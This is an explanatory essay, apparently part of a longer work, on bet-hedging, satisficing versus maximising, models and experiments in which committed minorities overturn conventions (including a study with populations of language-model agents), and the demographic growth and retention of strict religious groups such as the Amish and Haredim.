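Suppose half of all years are good. A germinated seed yields four new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and 90% of dormant seeds survive each year. A line whose seeds all germinate has the highest average yield but dies out in the first bad year. A line grows fastest in the long run if about 35% of its seeds germinate each year. It then doubles in a good year, instead of quadrupling, and shrinks to 58% of its size in a bad one. If three years in four are good, the best germination rate rises to about 68%.

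The Desert Laboratory on Tumamoc Hill in Arizona has 21 years of data on how well desert annuals reproduce. Its *bet hedging seed banks* reports that a smaller fraction of seeds germinates in species whose reproductive success varies more from year to year.

Causation could also run the other way. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection* suggests that a large store of dormant seeds protects a species from bad years, so mutations that make the growing plants' success more variable can spread in it. Comparing living species cannot easily show whether dormancy or variable success came first. Dormancy is also not purely a blind precaution, because germination seems to partly track the quality of the coming season, but the match is too imperfect to remove the need for hedging.

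### Enough food or as much as possible

Studies of foraging animals bear more directly on maximising and satisficing, because the animals repeatedly choose whether to keep searching. In 1992, the ecologist David Ward proposed that satisficing could explain why optimal foraging models often fail. Peter Nonacs and Lawrence Dill defended the optimality approach the following year. The two hypotheses are hard to separate because they often predict the same behaviour.

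A hypothetical bird takes nine minutes to travel between berry bushes. Berries get harder to find as it feeds, so after t minutes at a bush it has eaten 100t/(t + 4). Its average intake, including travel time, is highest if it leaves each bush after six minutes, which gives it 60 berries per 15-minute cycle, or four a minute. At that moment, the rate at which it is finding berries has also fallen to four a minute. This illustrates the marginal value theorem, according to which a forager does best to leave when its current rate falls to the highest average rate it can achieve in the habitat.

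A satisficer that leaves a bush when its yield falls below four berries a minute behaves the same way as a maximiser. Even a poor threshold may reduce its intake only slightly. If it stays for nine minutes instead of six, it averages 3.85 berries a minute, 4% below the maximum. Researchers would need precise measurements to detect such a loss, and selection would act on it only weakly.

Animals often stay longer than the theorem predicts. Yohay Carmel and Yakov Ben-Haim explained this in 2005 as "robust satisficing", in which an animal tries to secure an adequate intake even if its estimates are badly wrong. A bird that stays at a familiar bush depends less on bushes it has not seen. But a bird that maximised its chance of survival might stay as long if hawks were likely to catch it flying between bushes. Similarly, a bird that stops feeding early may have had enough, or may be hiding because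 one more berry is not worth the danger.

In *Evolution of innate behavioral strategies through competitive population dynamics*, Liang and Brinkman (2022) simulated the births and deaths of foragers without assuming that evolution maximises any objective. Their agents moved around a grid with five grades of site, and better sites gave higher birth rates. Each agent inherited, with small random changes, a rate of leaving each grade of site. From time to time, a random cull reduced the population to 500.

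After 20,000 culls, the agents left sites of the three poorest grades almost as fast as the model allowed and rarely left the best sites. Most also left second-best sites quickly, but their leaving rates varied widely because selection there was weak. The agents behaved much like satisficers that all accepted the best sites but varied in whether they accepted the second-best.

When sites were plentiful relative to agents, Liang and Brinkman could derive a single quantity that the most successful agents maximised, but they could not do so in more crowded conditions, where many types coexisted for very long periods. At the highest densities, the order of success reversed. Although these results come from a simulation, they show how selection can produce sensible foraging without maximising any fixed quantity.

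Experiments on risk are a clearer test, because an animal trying to survive should gamble only if a steady ration would leave it to starve. Around 1980, Thomas Caraco and colleagues let juncos, small North American sparrows, choose between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. Birds that could meet their needs with the fixed number tended to prefer it, while hungrier birds tended to prefer the variable one. If the birds had been maximising only their average intake, hunger would have given them no reason to change their preference.

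Later experiments on other animals gave mixed results, and a 2013 review by Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden found little reliable support for the predicted switch. Even a clear switch would fit maximising the chance of survival as well as satisficing. The junco experiments recorded the birds' choices but did not measure whether either choice led to more descendants.

### Graduates looking for jobs

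Psychologists usually measure maximising in people with questionnaires. In 2006, Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Barry Schwartz reported on students who had completed such a questionnaire in the autumn of their final year and then looked for jobs. Students with strong maximising tendencies got starting salaries 20% higher than students with weak ones. They were also less satisfied with their jobs and felt worse throughout the search. The researchers linked these effects to maximisers' greater reliance on outside sources of information and their preoccupation with other options, including ones that never materialised.

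Nobody could randomly assign the students a way of searching, so other differences between them, such as ambition, may explain some of the gap in pay.

Higher pay is also not the same as higher fitness. It would make maximising more common only if well-paid maximisers raised more children who shared the habit or attracted more imitators, and the study measured neither. A maximiser's salary might impress a younger colleague, but the maximiser's complaints about the job might put that colleague off.

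Later researchers questioned what the original questionnaire measures. In 2008, Gergana Nenkov and colleagues divided its items into three groups, covering high standards, searching through alternatives and difficulty deciding. That year, Dalia Diab, Michael Gillespie and Scott Highhouse introduced a scale focused on wanting the best, and found that people who scored high on it were not notably unhappy. The unhappiness may therefore come more from constant comparison and indecision than from wanting the best.

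It is similarly unclear whether maximising caused the higher salaries. A graduate who rejects every offer below $60,000 and accepts the first that reaches it has high standards but is still satisficing. If high standards raised the graduates' pay, the result supports setting a high aspiration level as much as it supports maximising.

### From growth rates to values

A movement could fail in the ways that the fast-growing microbes and programs did. It might recruit so quickly that new members garble its message, or adopt a method that works at first but blocks better ones later. But neither weakness follows from having a single value. A group devoted only to preventing malaria could change its methods every year, and having a dozen aims wouldn't stop a group from using the same failing methods for decades. The experiments compare fast growth with tolerance of errors and room for improvement,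 and a single-value movement could have any of these traits.

Values also spread differently from bacterial traits. A bacterium inherits nearly everything from one parent, whereas a person can take up a cause from a stranger, drop it a year later, or persuade others to change it. People can also foresee changes for which a bacterial lineage would be unprepared. In the laboratory, the experimenters decided which traits selection favoured, but movements outside it compete for members, money and political power at the same time, and success in one may set them back in another.

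A direct test would compare groups that differed only in how single-mindedly they pursued a value. Researchers would have to count the members each group gained by birth and persuasion and the members it lost, for long enough to see early leads disappear. The 883 generations that Woods and colleagues observed would take about 22,000 years in people.

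## Committed minorities in models and laboratory experiments

A small group might win over a whole population by persuasion alone. Most research on this possibility concerns adults who influence one another. It examines the effect of a committed minority, a small group whose members never change their position. But children also learn values at home, and a model of upbringing gives different results about how much a group can gain through intensity.

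### Parents against the rest of society

Ethnic and religious traits often survive for generations among people surrounded by a different majority. According to Bisin and Verdier's survey *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, this resilience motivates much of the research on how parents pass on values. Their 2001 paper, *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, models two groups, a and b, in which every parent has one child. A parent passes on the family's trait with probability d, which depends on the parent's effort. If the parent fails, the child copies a random member of the whole population.

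If group a has a share q of the population, its own children end up in it with probability d_a + (1 − d_a)q, and b's children join it with probability (1 − d_b)q. From one generation to the next, a's share therefore changes by

q(1 − q)(d_a − d_b).

The group grows as long as its parents succeed more often than the other group's parents do.

Bisin and Verdier assume that parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own standards, so they would rather have a child who shares their trait. A group's "degree of intolerance", or intensity, is how much its parents mind having a child who doesn't. Parents have less reason to make an effort to pass on their trait when most people already share it, because the child will probably pick it up anyway. If the effort needed to succeed with probability d lowers a parent's utility by d²/2, the best choice of d is the group's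 intensity multiplied by the share of people without the trait.

Suppose group a has an intensity of 0.6 and group b an intensity of 0.3. Then d_a is 0.6(1 − q) and d_b is 0.3q, which are equal when q is two-thirds. If group a starts at 1% of the population, it reaches half after about 12 generations and 64% after 20, but it never passes two-thirds. As it grows, its parents make less effort and parents in the shrinking group make more, until both succeed with probability 0.2. Even with an intensity of 1, the highest this formula allows, group a would stop at 77%.

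At the balance point, the two groups' efforts cancel out. If all parents stopped trying, each group's share of the population would stay the same and everyone would be spared the effort, which is why Bisin and Verdier call the outcome inefficient.

The ceiling exists because parents in the model care only whether their own child shares their values. A movement that wanted everyone to share its values would have a reason to keep up the effort after becoming the majority. If its parents kept succeeding 60% of the time, it would grow to include the whole population, since the other group's parents never succeed more than 30% of the time.

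Coexistence depends on other assumptions too:

- A group whose parents don't mind which trait their child has makes no effort, and disappears if its rival makes any.
- With three groups, a mild one can also disappear. If two groups with an intensity of 0.6 each have half the population, their parents succeed with probability 0.3. A tiny third group with an intensity of 0.2 can manage only 0.2, although nearly everyone is an outsider to it.
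- Parents' effort may work only if society supports it. In one of Bisin and Verdier's variants, a parent can succeed only if a randomly chosen role model has the same trait. With intensities of 0.6 and 0.3, the more intense group then takes over if it starts above one-third of the population and dies out if it starts below.
- In a second paper, Bisin and Verdier (2001) show that if parents instead judge their children's lives by the children's own preferences, the population ends up with a single type of preference.

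Fixed differences in birth rates shift the balance between the two groups in the basic model, but both still survive.

### The naming game

Models of persuasion among adults often use the naming game, in which people try to agree on a word. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, studied a version with two names, A and B. Everyone knows one of the names or both, and each encounter follows three rules:

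1. A random speaker says one of the names they know to a random listener.
2. If the listener already knows that name, both people forget the other one.
3. If the listener doesn't know it, they add it and keep the name they had.

At the start, a committed minority uses A and everyone else uses B. Committed members follow the same rules as everyone else when they speak, but they never learn B or give up A.

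A person who knows only B has to hear A twice to switch, first to learn A and then to drop B. When the committed minority is small, that person will usually meet someone who uses B before hearing A a second time, and forget A. If 5% of a very large population is committed, then according to the model's equations about 89% of people know only B, 5.5% know both names, and less than 1% know only A, besides the committed 5%. The population stays close to that mixture.

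But converts also speak, so each one makes the next conversion slightly easier. When the committed share reaches about 9.8%, conversions outnumber relapses and everyone ends up using A. The change is abrupt, since just below the threshold about 65% of people still know only B.

The threshold also affects how long agreement takes. Below it, any finite population would eventually agree through a long enough run of chance conversions, but the average wait grows exponentially with population size. Above it, the wait grows only logarithmically, so doubling the population adds a fixed amount of time.

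The 10% figure is specific to these rules. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, added two adjustable features to the game and still found a threshold. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) puts the threshold between 10% and 40% when people differ in how committed they are.

*Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) finds that the committed minority needed to convert a population shrinks as the opinions of the uncommitted become more diverse.

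### Opponents who will not move either

The 10% result assumes that nobody is committed to the old name. In *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011) added a group committed to the old name, B, which rules out complete agreement. In a simulated network of 200 people, with 10% committed to the new name, A, and 10% to B, only about 5% of the population had converted to A after 2,500 steps. When 12.5% were committed to A, most of the uncommitted switched to A within 250 steps.

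The lead that a challenger needs shrinks as the opposition grows, and disappears when each side's committed group makes up about 16.2% of the population. Above that level, a slightly larger committed group brings only slightly more support, with no sudden change. With 20% of the population committed to each name, the equations give a remaining 60% made up of about 23% who know only A, 23% who know only B and 14% who know both.

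### Conversations in larger groups

People often talk in groups, and may keep an old habit after learning a new one. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues added both features to the naming game in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021). A speaker says a name to a whole group, which can agree on it only if every listener already knows it. If they all do, the group drops the other name with probability β. Otherwise, everyone keeps the names they had, and anyone who didn't know the spoken name learns it.

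Iacopini and colleagues ran the model on records of who met whom in several places, including a French high school with 327 people. A single committed person converted the whole school in about 95% of runs when β was 0.336, but failed to when β was 1, as in the original game.

Reluctance to drop names helps the minority because it applies to both names. Someone who has learned A keeps it through many conversations in which others use B, while the committed person goes on repeating A. But if people are too reluctant, the two names coexist. With 3% committed, the names coexisted at a β of 0.28, A took over at 0.41, and the majority's name survived at much higher values.

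Group size has a mixed effect. Larger groups agree less easily on the minority's name, but each agreement converts more people. The minority therefore wins across a wider range of β in pairs and in groups of 40 than in groups of five. The paper reports no experiment supporting these figures, and its very low threshold requires people who readily learn the new name. Refusing to learn it would be a different kind of reluctance, and would protect the old convention.

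### An experiment with 194 people

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a threshold exists among real people. They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met a random partner from their group, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though their total could not fall below zero. They saw only their own and their partner's choices, and did not know the group's size.

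Every group soon settled on a name. Confederates of the researchers then entered a different one, such as "Mary", for the rest of the game. The researchers set the confederates' share of each group at between 15% and 35%.

In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name in the last round. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, most participants switched. Adoption reached 72% to 100% in groups with 25% to 27% confederates, and 100% where the share was 31%. In one pair of groups that differed by a single confederate, the new name took over only in the group with the additional confederate.

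The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%, so the experiment places the threshold only somewhere in that range. It also used just ten groups, each with one minority size. But the result is consistent with a model in which players use whichever name was most common in their last 12 observations. That model has a threshold of about 24%, well above the naming game's 10%, because a few encounters with the new name are not enough to change a player's choice.

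A modest increase in the minority's size can make other players much more likely to switch. In a large population where nobody has switched yet, a player will find the new name in a majority of 12 random encounters only about 0.07% of the time if 15% of the population uses it. If 25% use it, this happens about 1.4% of the time, or some 20 times as often. Each player who switches raises the chance for the others. Longer memories make a convention harder to overturn. Centola and colleagues report that the threshold rises to about 40% if players remember 100 encounters.

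### Populations of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated the exercise with AI agents. Each population consisted of copies of one of four language models, released in 2023 and 2024. Each agent received a record of its recent encounters and chose a single letter as a name. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its own points and did not mention that it belonged to a larger population.

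All four kinds of population settled on a shared name without central direction. In the tests with two letters, the agents' early behaviour was close to win-stay, lose-shift. Agents running Llama 3.1 kept their name 99.4% of the time after a match in the first encounter and changed it 97.3% of the time after a mismatch.

Most populations settled on the letter M, although agents with no history chose Q and M about equally often. This bias came from how agents responded to particular histories. For instance, an agent running Llama 3.1 that had failed first with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, but one that had failed first with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time.

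Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents to populations of 24 or 48 that had already agreed on a letter. The share needed to overturn the agreement ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population was using. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents that started with the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

These results make it hard to treat 10% or 25% as a general threshold. The committed agents behaved identically in every test, so their persistence cannot explain why the share needed was about 30 times as large in one case as in another. A convention that suits its users' habits can resist a large committed group, whereas a very small group may be enough to overturn one that doesn't.

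### Refusing to change and maximising a value

A committed agent in these studies repeats one action whatever happens. A maximiser would do so only if repetition best served the value it maximises. For example, someone trying to minimise animal suffering might eat meat at a dinner if refusing would put the hosts off the cause. Someone committed to never eating meat, who is the kind of agent that counts as committed in the naming game, would refuse it, even though their aim can be fully met with a plate of vegetables.

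The majority in the experiments was closer to maximising than the minority. Centola's participants earned money by matching their partners, and the language models were instructed to pursue points, but the committed players ignored these rewards. In a group of 24 with six confederates, before anyone has switched, an ordinary participant would match a partner in 17 of 23 encounters and gain about 4.8 cents a round. A confederate paid on the same terms would match in 5 of 23 and lose about 5.7 cents.

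If players had copied whoever earned the most, the confederates' behaviour would therefore have disappeared. It lasted because the researchers kept it going. Until a real movement reaches the threshold, it has to find members who will bear such losses, or reward them in some other way. The models also leave out this stage, because they fix the number of committed members at the start.

Even when the minority wins, selection favours only the name it uses, and the trait of never changing one's mind stays as rare as before. The converts use the new name because their partners do, and a later minority of the same size could convert them again. In Bisin and Verdier's model, by contrast, parents pass on the intensity along with the trait, because the children later judge their own children by the values they acquired. That intensity is not maximising either, because it measures how much parents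 mind a child joining the other group, and a family with a dozen modest customs may mind as much as a family devoted to one cause.

Commitment can also vary in strength. *Network resilience* (2020) describes measuring this strength by the number of successive encounters with the opposing opinion needed to change an agent's mind.

### Thresholds outside the laboratory

A name for a face is an arbitrary convention, so participants had no reason to prefer one name to another. Once most of the group had switched, the remaining participants could also earn money by switching. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues likewise recommend their model for opinions that people can change with little to lose. Giving away a tenth of one's income is different, because the donor loses the money even if everyone else donates too.

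Centola and colleagues extended their model to players who prefer one name. If a match on the old name is worth twice as much as a match on the new one, a player switches only when more than two-thirds of remembered partners use the new name. A committed minority could still succeed, and if players preferred the new name by the same ratio, a minority of less than 10% was enough. But a match on the new name was still worth something. If adopting it were worth nothing, or felt wrong, no number of encounters would make a player in this model switch. To spread a value that requires sacrifice, a movement would first have to change what people gain from adopting it, for example by offering friendship or by shaming those who refuse.

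It is also unclear which population a real movement should measure itself against. Experimental groups had 20 to 30 members who met at random, while a country contains workplaces, towns and professions whose members mostly deal with one another. A quarter could mean 15 million people in a country of 60 million or three people on a 12-member committee. Centola and colleagues suggest that their result may apply to online communities and to organisations with clear boundaries and clear expectations among colleagues, but warn that 25% is not a universal figure.

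Claims about famous political changes are weaker. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues cite the American civil-rights movement, which they say began its rise shortly after African Americans passed 10% of the population. But that percentage includes many people who were not activists and leaves out activists of other races. Boleslaw Szymanski, one of the team, saw a similar process in the uprisings then under way in Tunisia and Egypt, according to *Minority Rules* (2011), a press release from the researchers' university, RPI. But a ruler can also fall quickly without any change of opinion, because citizens who already opposed him find the courage to protest.

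Both examples also involved determined opponents, as disputes about values usually do. The model with two committed groups fits such disputes better than the original 10% result, and it allows a long deadlock or slow gains as readily as a sudden victory.

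## Strict religious groups, communes and value movements in the record

Records of births, baptisms and departures show how some strict religious groups have maintained a committed membership for centuries, despite the losses that commitment brings.

### Why a church might gain from costly demands

Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and stigma*, treats a religion as a club whose members produce most of its benefits for one another. Worship, mutual aid and friendship are worth more when other members put a lot into them. Casual members can free-ride, enjoying what others provide while contributing little. A church cannot easily measure devotion and charge the half-hearted more, but it can impose a rule that people visibly keep or break, such as a dress code or a ban on alcohol.

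Suppose a church has 50 committed members who each give ten hours a month and 50 casual members who each give two. Everyone's benefit equals the average contribution, 6, and a casual member could get 3 from doing something else. The church then bans theatres, taverns and outside clubs. The ban reduces each committed member's benefit by 2, because they seldom went, and each casual member's by 8. The casual members leave, the average contribution rises to 10, and each committed member ends up with 8 instead of 6. A casual person who joined would get only 2, less than the 3 available elsewhere, so casual people stay away.

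The ban works because casual members lose more from it than committed members do. If everyone lost the same amount, the loss would have to be more than 7 to keep casual members out, and committed members would then be left with less than 3, which is half of what they had before.

The congregation also shrinks from 100 people to 50, and its total effort falls from 600 hours to 500. If 20 of the casual members instead gave up their outside pleasures and contributed ten hours each, the total would rise to 700. Iannaccone expected strictness to drive some people out and make others take part fully. His theory therefore predicts that strict groups will have devoted members, but not necessarily that they will have many members.

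### Devotion and growth in American churches

Iannaccone's 1994 paper *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* found, as predicted, that members of strict American denominations attended more services and gave a larger share of their income than members of mainstream ones. Strict denominations were also growing while mainstream ones declined, but this could have causes other than strictness. The sociologist Gerald Marwell disputed the paper's conclusions in a 1996 reply, *We Still Don't Know if Strict Churches Are Strong, Much Less Why*.

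In 2001, Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde offered a simpler explanation for the growth of conservative churches. Women in conservative Protestant denominations had more children and had them earlier. The researchers calculated that this accounted for 76% of the shift from mainline to conservative churches among Americans born between 1903 and 1973. Strictness may still have encouraged large families and kept children in the church, but on these figures, much less of the growth can have come from strictness attracting outsiders.

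Strictness can also repel useful people. Makowsky (2010), in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, notes that the club theory of why strict groups succeed does not explain the success of liberal ones. In his model, moderate groups dominate because demands for sacrifice also screen out wealthier people, who might have donated money. The Immanent Frame's *The stricter the smaller?* (2009) reports that *Holy Mavericks*, a book by Shayne Lee and Phillip Luke Sinitiere, rejects the strict-church thesis altogether. The book's subjects include Joel Osteen and Rick Warren, preachers who built very large congregations by adapting to popular culture.

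More recent evidence is disputed. The sociologists Schnabel and Bock found that moderate religion in the United States had declined since the late 1980s, while intense religion, measured by things such as very frequent practice and biblical literalism, had persisted. Critics of *The Continuing Persistence of Intense Religion in the United States* replied that intense religion had also declined, but very slowly. Even if Schnabel and Bock are right, intense believers are a growing share of religious Americans mainly because moderates are leaving.

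### Communes that lasted

Communes are a harder test, because a commune that cannot get its members to work soon closes. In 2000, the anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 American communes, most founded in the nineteenth century. Twenty years after founding, 39% of the religious communes were still open, compared with 6% of the secular ones. If the risk of closing had been constant, about 4.6% of the remaining religious communes and 13% of the remaining secular ones would have closed each year.

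Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, recorded the constraints and rituals that 83 of these nineteenth-century communes imposed. The constraints included bans on coffee, meat, tobacco, jewellery and, in some cases, sex. According to a summary in *The Economist*, quoted by Overcoming Bias, religious communes with more constraints lasted longer, but secular communes with more constraints did not.

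Costly rules helped religious communes but not secular ones, which suggests that they do more than keep out free-riders. According to *The Economist*'s summary, rules seem to sustain cooperation only if members also hold a belief that justifies them. A socialist who gives up coffee to save the commune money may later decide that the saving is not worth it, while someone who believes that God forbids coffee has less reason to reconsider. Henrich, who studies cultural evolution, argues that people commit more deeply to a belief when they see others make sacrifices for it. A strict rule may therefore help to persuade the next generation as well as screen the present one.

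The direction of causation is uncertain. A commune that lasts 60 years has more time to adopt rules, and to leave documents that mention them, than one that breaks up in its second year. The shortest-lived communes may have left no documents.

Bader, Mencken and Parker (2019), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, studied the survival of 454 modern American communes from 1995 onwards and found no significant direct effect of religion. Larger communes, older ones and those that owned their land were more likely to survive. But comparing communes of equal size and age could hide part of religion's influence. If shared faith helps a commune recruit members and get through its first decade, that help would be counted as an effect of size and age.

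### Amish and Haredi numbers

The Amish are a Christian group of Swiss and German descent who travel by horse and buggy and limit their use of modern technology. Haredim are ultra-Orthodox Jews, whose largest community is in Israel. Both groups have grown fast in rich countries where most people have small families.

| | Amish in North America | Haredim in Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 421,200 (June 2026) | 1.31 to 1.45 million (2025) |
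| Average yearly growth | 3.2% (2017–2026) | 3.5% to 4.2% |
| Births per woman | just over 6 | 6.2 to 6.5 |
| Young people who stay | 85% or more | about 86.5% |

The Amish count comes from Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), which puts the doubling time at about 20 years, but its totals suggest that growth has slowed recently. The increase since 2017 implies a doubling time of about 22 years, and last year's increase of 10,245 implies 28 years, though an estimate from a single year is not very reliable. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Thiehoff and Anderson, 2025) reports the same fertility, just over six children, in both census surveys and a large database of Amish records.

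Almost none of this growth comes from converts. The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that he and a colleague had found only 154 people who joined the Amish in the past 70 or 80 years. According to Amish America's *Only 154 People Have Joined the Amish in Nearly a Century*, these converts made up 0.146% of the baptised members alive in 2010, and many later left. Twenty-four of the 154 joined a small network of churches in Maine that hold services in English instead of German. A lower barrier seems to attract more recruits, although nobody has shown how well those churches keep their own children.

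The two Israeli counts differ because their compilers identify Haredim differently. Regev and Miletzky (2025) use an algorithm that draws on school records and other government files, and count 1.31 million Haredim, or 12.9% of the population (*State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*). Cahaner and Malach (2025) count 1.45 million, or 14.3% (*Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*).

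Regev and Miletzky estimate that 13.5% of young Haredim leave and 1.5% of young non-Haredi Jews join. If those rates apply to Israelis now aged 15 to 19, about 19,000 Haredim will leave and 7,000 other Jews will join. The joining rate is much lower, but it applies to a much larger population, so joiners replace more than a third of those who leave.

Tercatin reports in *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious* that, according to the support organisation Out for Change, around 13% of people born into Haredi homes between 1957 and 1961 had left. The share fell to about 7.5% for later cohorts, after Haredi society became more closed in the 1970s, then rose to 12.5% for those born between 1997 and 2001. The fall fits the idea that separation from the surrounding culture keeps children in, though the later rise shows that it does not work equally well in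 every period.

High retention may reflect the difficulty of leaving as well as devotion. Out for Change also found that 58% of men who had left worked in low-skilled occupations, compared with 33% of Haredi men. Someone who learned little English or mathematics at school may stay because it would be hard to find skilled work outside the community.

### A ceiling set by retention

Large families raise a group's numbers, but children who leave join the rest of the population. Suppose each strict couple has six children, or three per adult, and 60% of the children stay. All other adults exactly replace themselves, and nobody joins the strict group from outside. The strict group grows by a factor of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 per generation.

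If S is the number of strict adults and O the number of others, the next generation has

S′ = brS and O′ = O + b(1 − r)S,

where b is the number of children per strict adult and r is retention. At first, the leavers are a trickle into a large population. As the strict group grows, they come to dominate the growth of the others as well, until both groups are growing by the same factor, br. At that point brO = O + b(1 − r)S, so the ratio S/O is (br − 1)/(b(1 − r)), and the strict share of the whole population is

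(br − 1)/(b − 1).

With 3 children and 60% retention, the group's share of the population settles at 0.8/2, or 40%. With 90% retention, it settles at 1.7/2, or 85%. A group that starts at 1% gets most of the way to either level within ten generations.

| Generation | Strict share if 60% stay | Strict share if 90% stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 5% | 16% |
| 5 | 13% | 54% |
| 10 | 36% | 85% |
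| 15 | 40% | 85% |

Retention matters more than family size once families are large. If strict adults had 6 children each instead of 3, with 60% retention, their share of the population would level off at 52% instead of 40%. With just 2 children each and 90% retention, it would level off at 80%. In this model the strict share cannot stay above the retention rate r at any family size, because a fraction 1 − r of each new generation leaves. If strict adults average fewer than one child each who stays (br < 1), their share shrinks to nothing.

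After ten generations with 60% retention, about 90% of the population would be descended from the original strict 1%, assuming the two groups don't intermarry. Most of those descendants would not be strict, because they or their ancestors had left, so strict members would still be a minority of the population.

But people who leave may keep part of what they learned. Of the former Haredim in the data that Out for Change used, 46% called themselves religious and 20% traditional-religious, while only 18% had become secular. A value that people keep after leaving, such as belief in God, can spread further than the group.

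If other people have c children per adult instead of 1, the limit becomes (br − c)/(b − c). American women now have about 1.5 children on average, so c is about 0.75. The Amish average of 6.1 makes b about 3.05, and with 85% retention the limit is 80%. As a check on the model, these numbers imply that the Amish population should grow by a factor of about 2.6 per generation. With 30-year generations, that is 3.2% a year, the same as the average since 2017.

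### Will strict groups inherit the future?

Secular people in rich countries have too few children to replace themselves, while closed religious groups have many and keep most of them in the group. In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann expected this difference to reverse secularisation in the West during this century. The economist Robin Hanson argues more broadly that if fertility stays low almost everywhere, the world's population will shrink for generations, and the descendants of small, insular, fertile groups such as the Amish and Haredim will replace today's dominant culture within a few centuries.

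If the Amish kept doubling every 20 years, they would reach 170 million, about half of the present American population, in around 170 years. At last year's slower growth rate, it would take more than 240 years.

Few groups have kept such rates for that long. The Hutterites, another Anabaptist group, were once the standard example of unrestricted childbearing. *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* gives an average of around 10 children per married woman in cohorts born up to the early 1900s, but Hutterite families have since become much smaller. Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) describes a gentler decline among the Amish of Geauga, Ohio, where women born in the first half of the twentieth century had more than seven children on average and later cohorts had fewer.

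For most of the 1970s, Israel's Arab citizens had higher fertility than its Haredim, according to Regev and Miletzky. A forecaster who extended those rates would have wrongly expected Arab fertility to stay higher. It has fallen from 6.2 births per woman in 1973 to 2.6, while Haredi fertility rose from 4.8 in 1955 to a peak of 7.3 in 2003 and has since come down to 6.2.

Some forecasters have accordingly lowered their projections of Israel's Haredi population. The Jerusalem Post's *Haredi population projections to be less than previous estimates* reports that the official forecast once had Haredim making up 50% of Israel's Jews by 2059, whereas Taub Center researchers, using school enrolments, expected 35%. Regev and Miletzky project that Haredim will make up about 23% of the whole population by 2065 if their fertility stays at 6.2 children per woman, or 18% if it averages 5, compared with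 an official projection of 32%. But an Israel Democracy Institute report, covered in Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*, expects a share close to 23% by 2050, 15 years earlier.

Kaufmann and Hanson can reply to evidence of falling average fertility that a strict population is itself a mixture, and its most fertile and closed parts grow fastest. Hasidic Haredim, who follow hereditary rabbinic leaders, have 7.0 births per woman, against 5.3 among Sephardi Haredim, whose families came from North Africa and the Middle East. The Israel Democracy Institute also puts the leaving rate in established Sephardi Haredi families at around 20%, much higher than in the other streams. Hasidim are now slightly fewer than Sephardi Haredim (384,000 to 424,000), but the difference in births alone would make them the larger group within a generation. Average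 fertility could therefore fall for a time and then rise again as the more fertile groups' share grows. But Hasidic fertility has also fallen, from 7.8 in 2003.

The reply also requires children to resemble their parents in fertility. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites correlations of only 0.07 to 0.09 between the family sizes of Amish couples who married from 1820 to 1879 and those of their parents. Those couples did not use birth control, so the correlation is weak evidence about people who choose how many children to have. But it suggests that the Amish passed on membership of a group in which nearly everyone had many children. A shared norm of this kind can also change for everyone at once.

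Growth may undermine the conditions that allowed it. Many Haredi men study religious texts full time. Their number recently rose to 169,366 in 2023, which Cahaner and Malach attribute largely to increased state support. Haredi households spend about a third as much on income tax, social security and health insurance as other households. There are now nearly seven other Israelis for every Haredi, but there would be just over three if Haredim reached 23% of the population. Either more Haredim would have to take paid work or the rest of the country would have to accept a heavier burden, and the effect of either on family size and retention is hard to predict. The Amish, who mostly support themselves, depend less on their neighbours' taxes but still need affordable rural land.

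### Groups that grew by conversion

The Shakers, a Christian sect that flourished in the United States in the nineteenth century, show what happens when no children are born into a group for it to retain. They practised celibacy, shared their property and worshipped with ecstatic dancing. At their height they had several thousand members, and now they have two or three.

The size of a group without births settles at the number of recruits per year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. With 200 recruits a year and an average stay of 20 years, it levels off at 4,000 members. If recruitment falls to 10 a year, it shrinks towards 200, however devoted its members are. The celibate Shakers also raised orphans and other children, but most left as adults. Even so, the Shakers have lasted for about 250 years, far longer than almost any other commune of their time, which makes them a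 success by the measure of survival despite their failure to stay large.

Early Christianity is a famous case of growth from a tiny start. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% per decade. At that rate, there would be about 6.3 million by the year 300 (1,000 × 1.4^26), roughly a tenth of the Roman Empire's population, and about 34 million by 350. This growth doesn't require mass conversions or miracles, since 40% per decade is only 3.4% a year, close to the present growth of the Amish and Haredim.

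Stark chose his rate because it leads from a plausible starting number to historians' rough estimates for around AD 300, and because the Mormons had grown at a similar pace, so it is not an independent measurement. The result is very sensitive to the rate. At 30% per decade, there would have been about 0.9 million Christians in 300, and at 50% about 38 million. Stark's calculation shows only that steady growth could explain the rise of Christianity.

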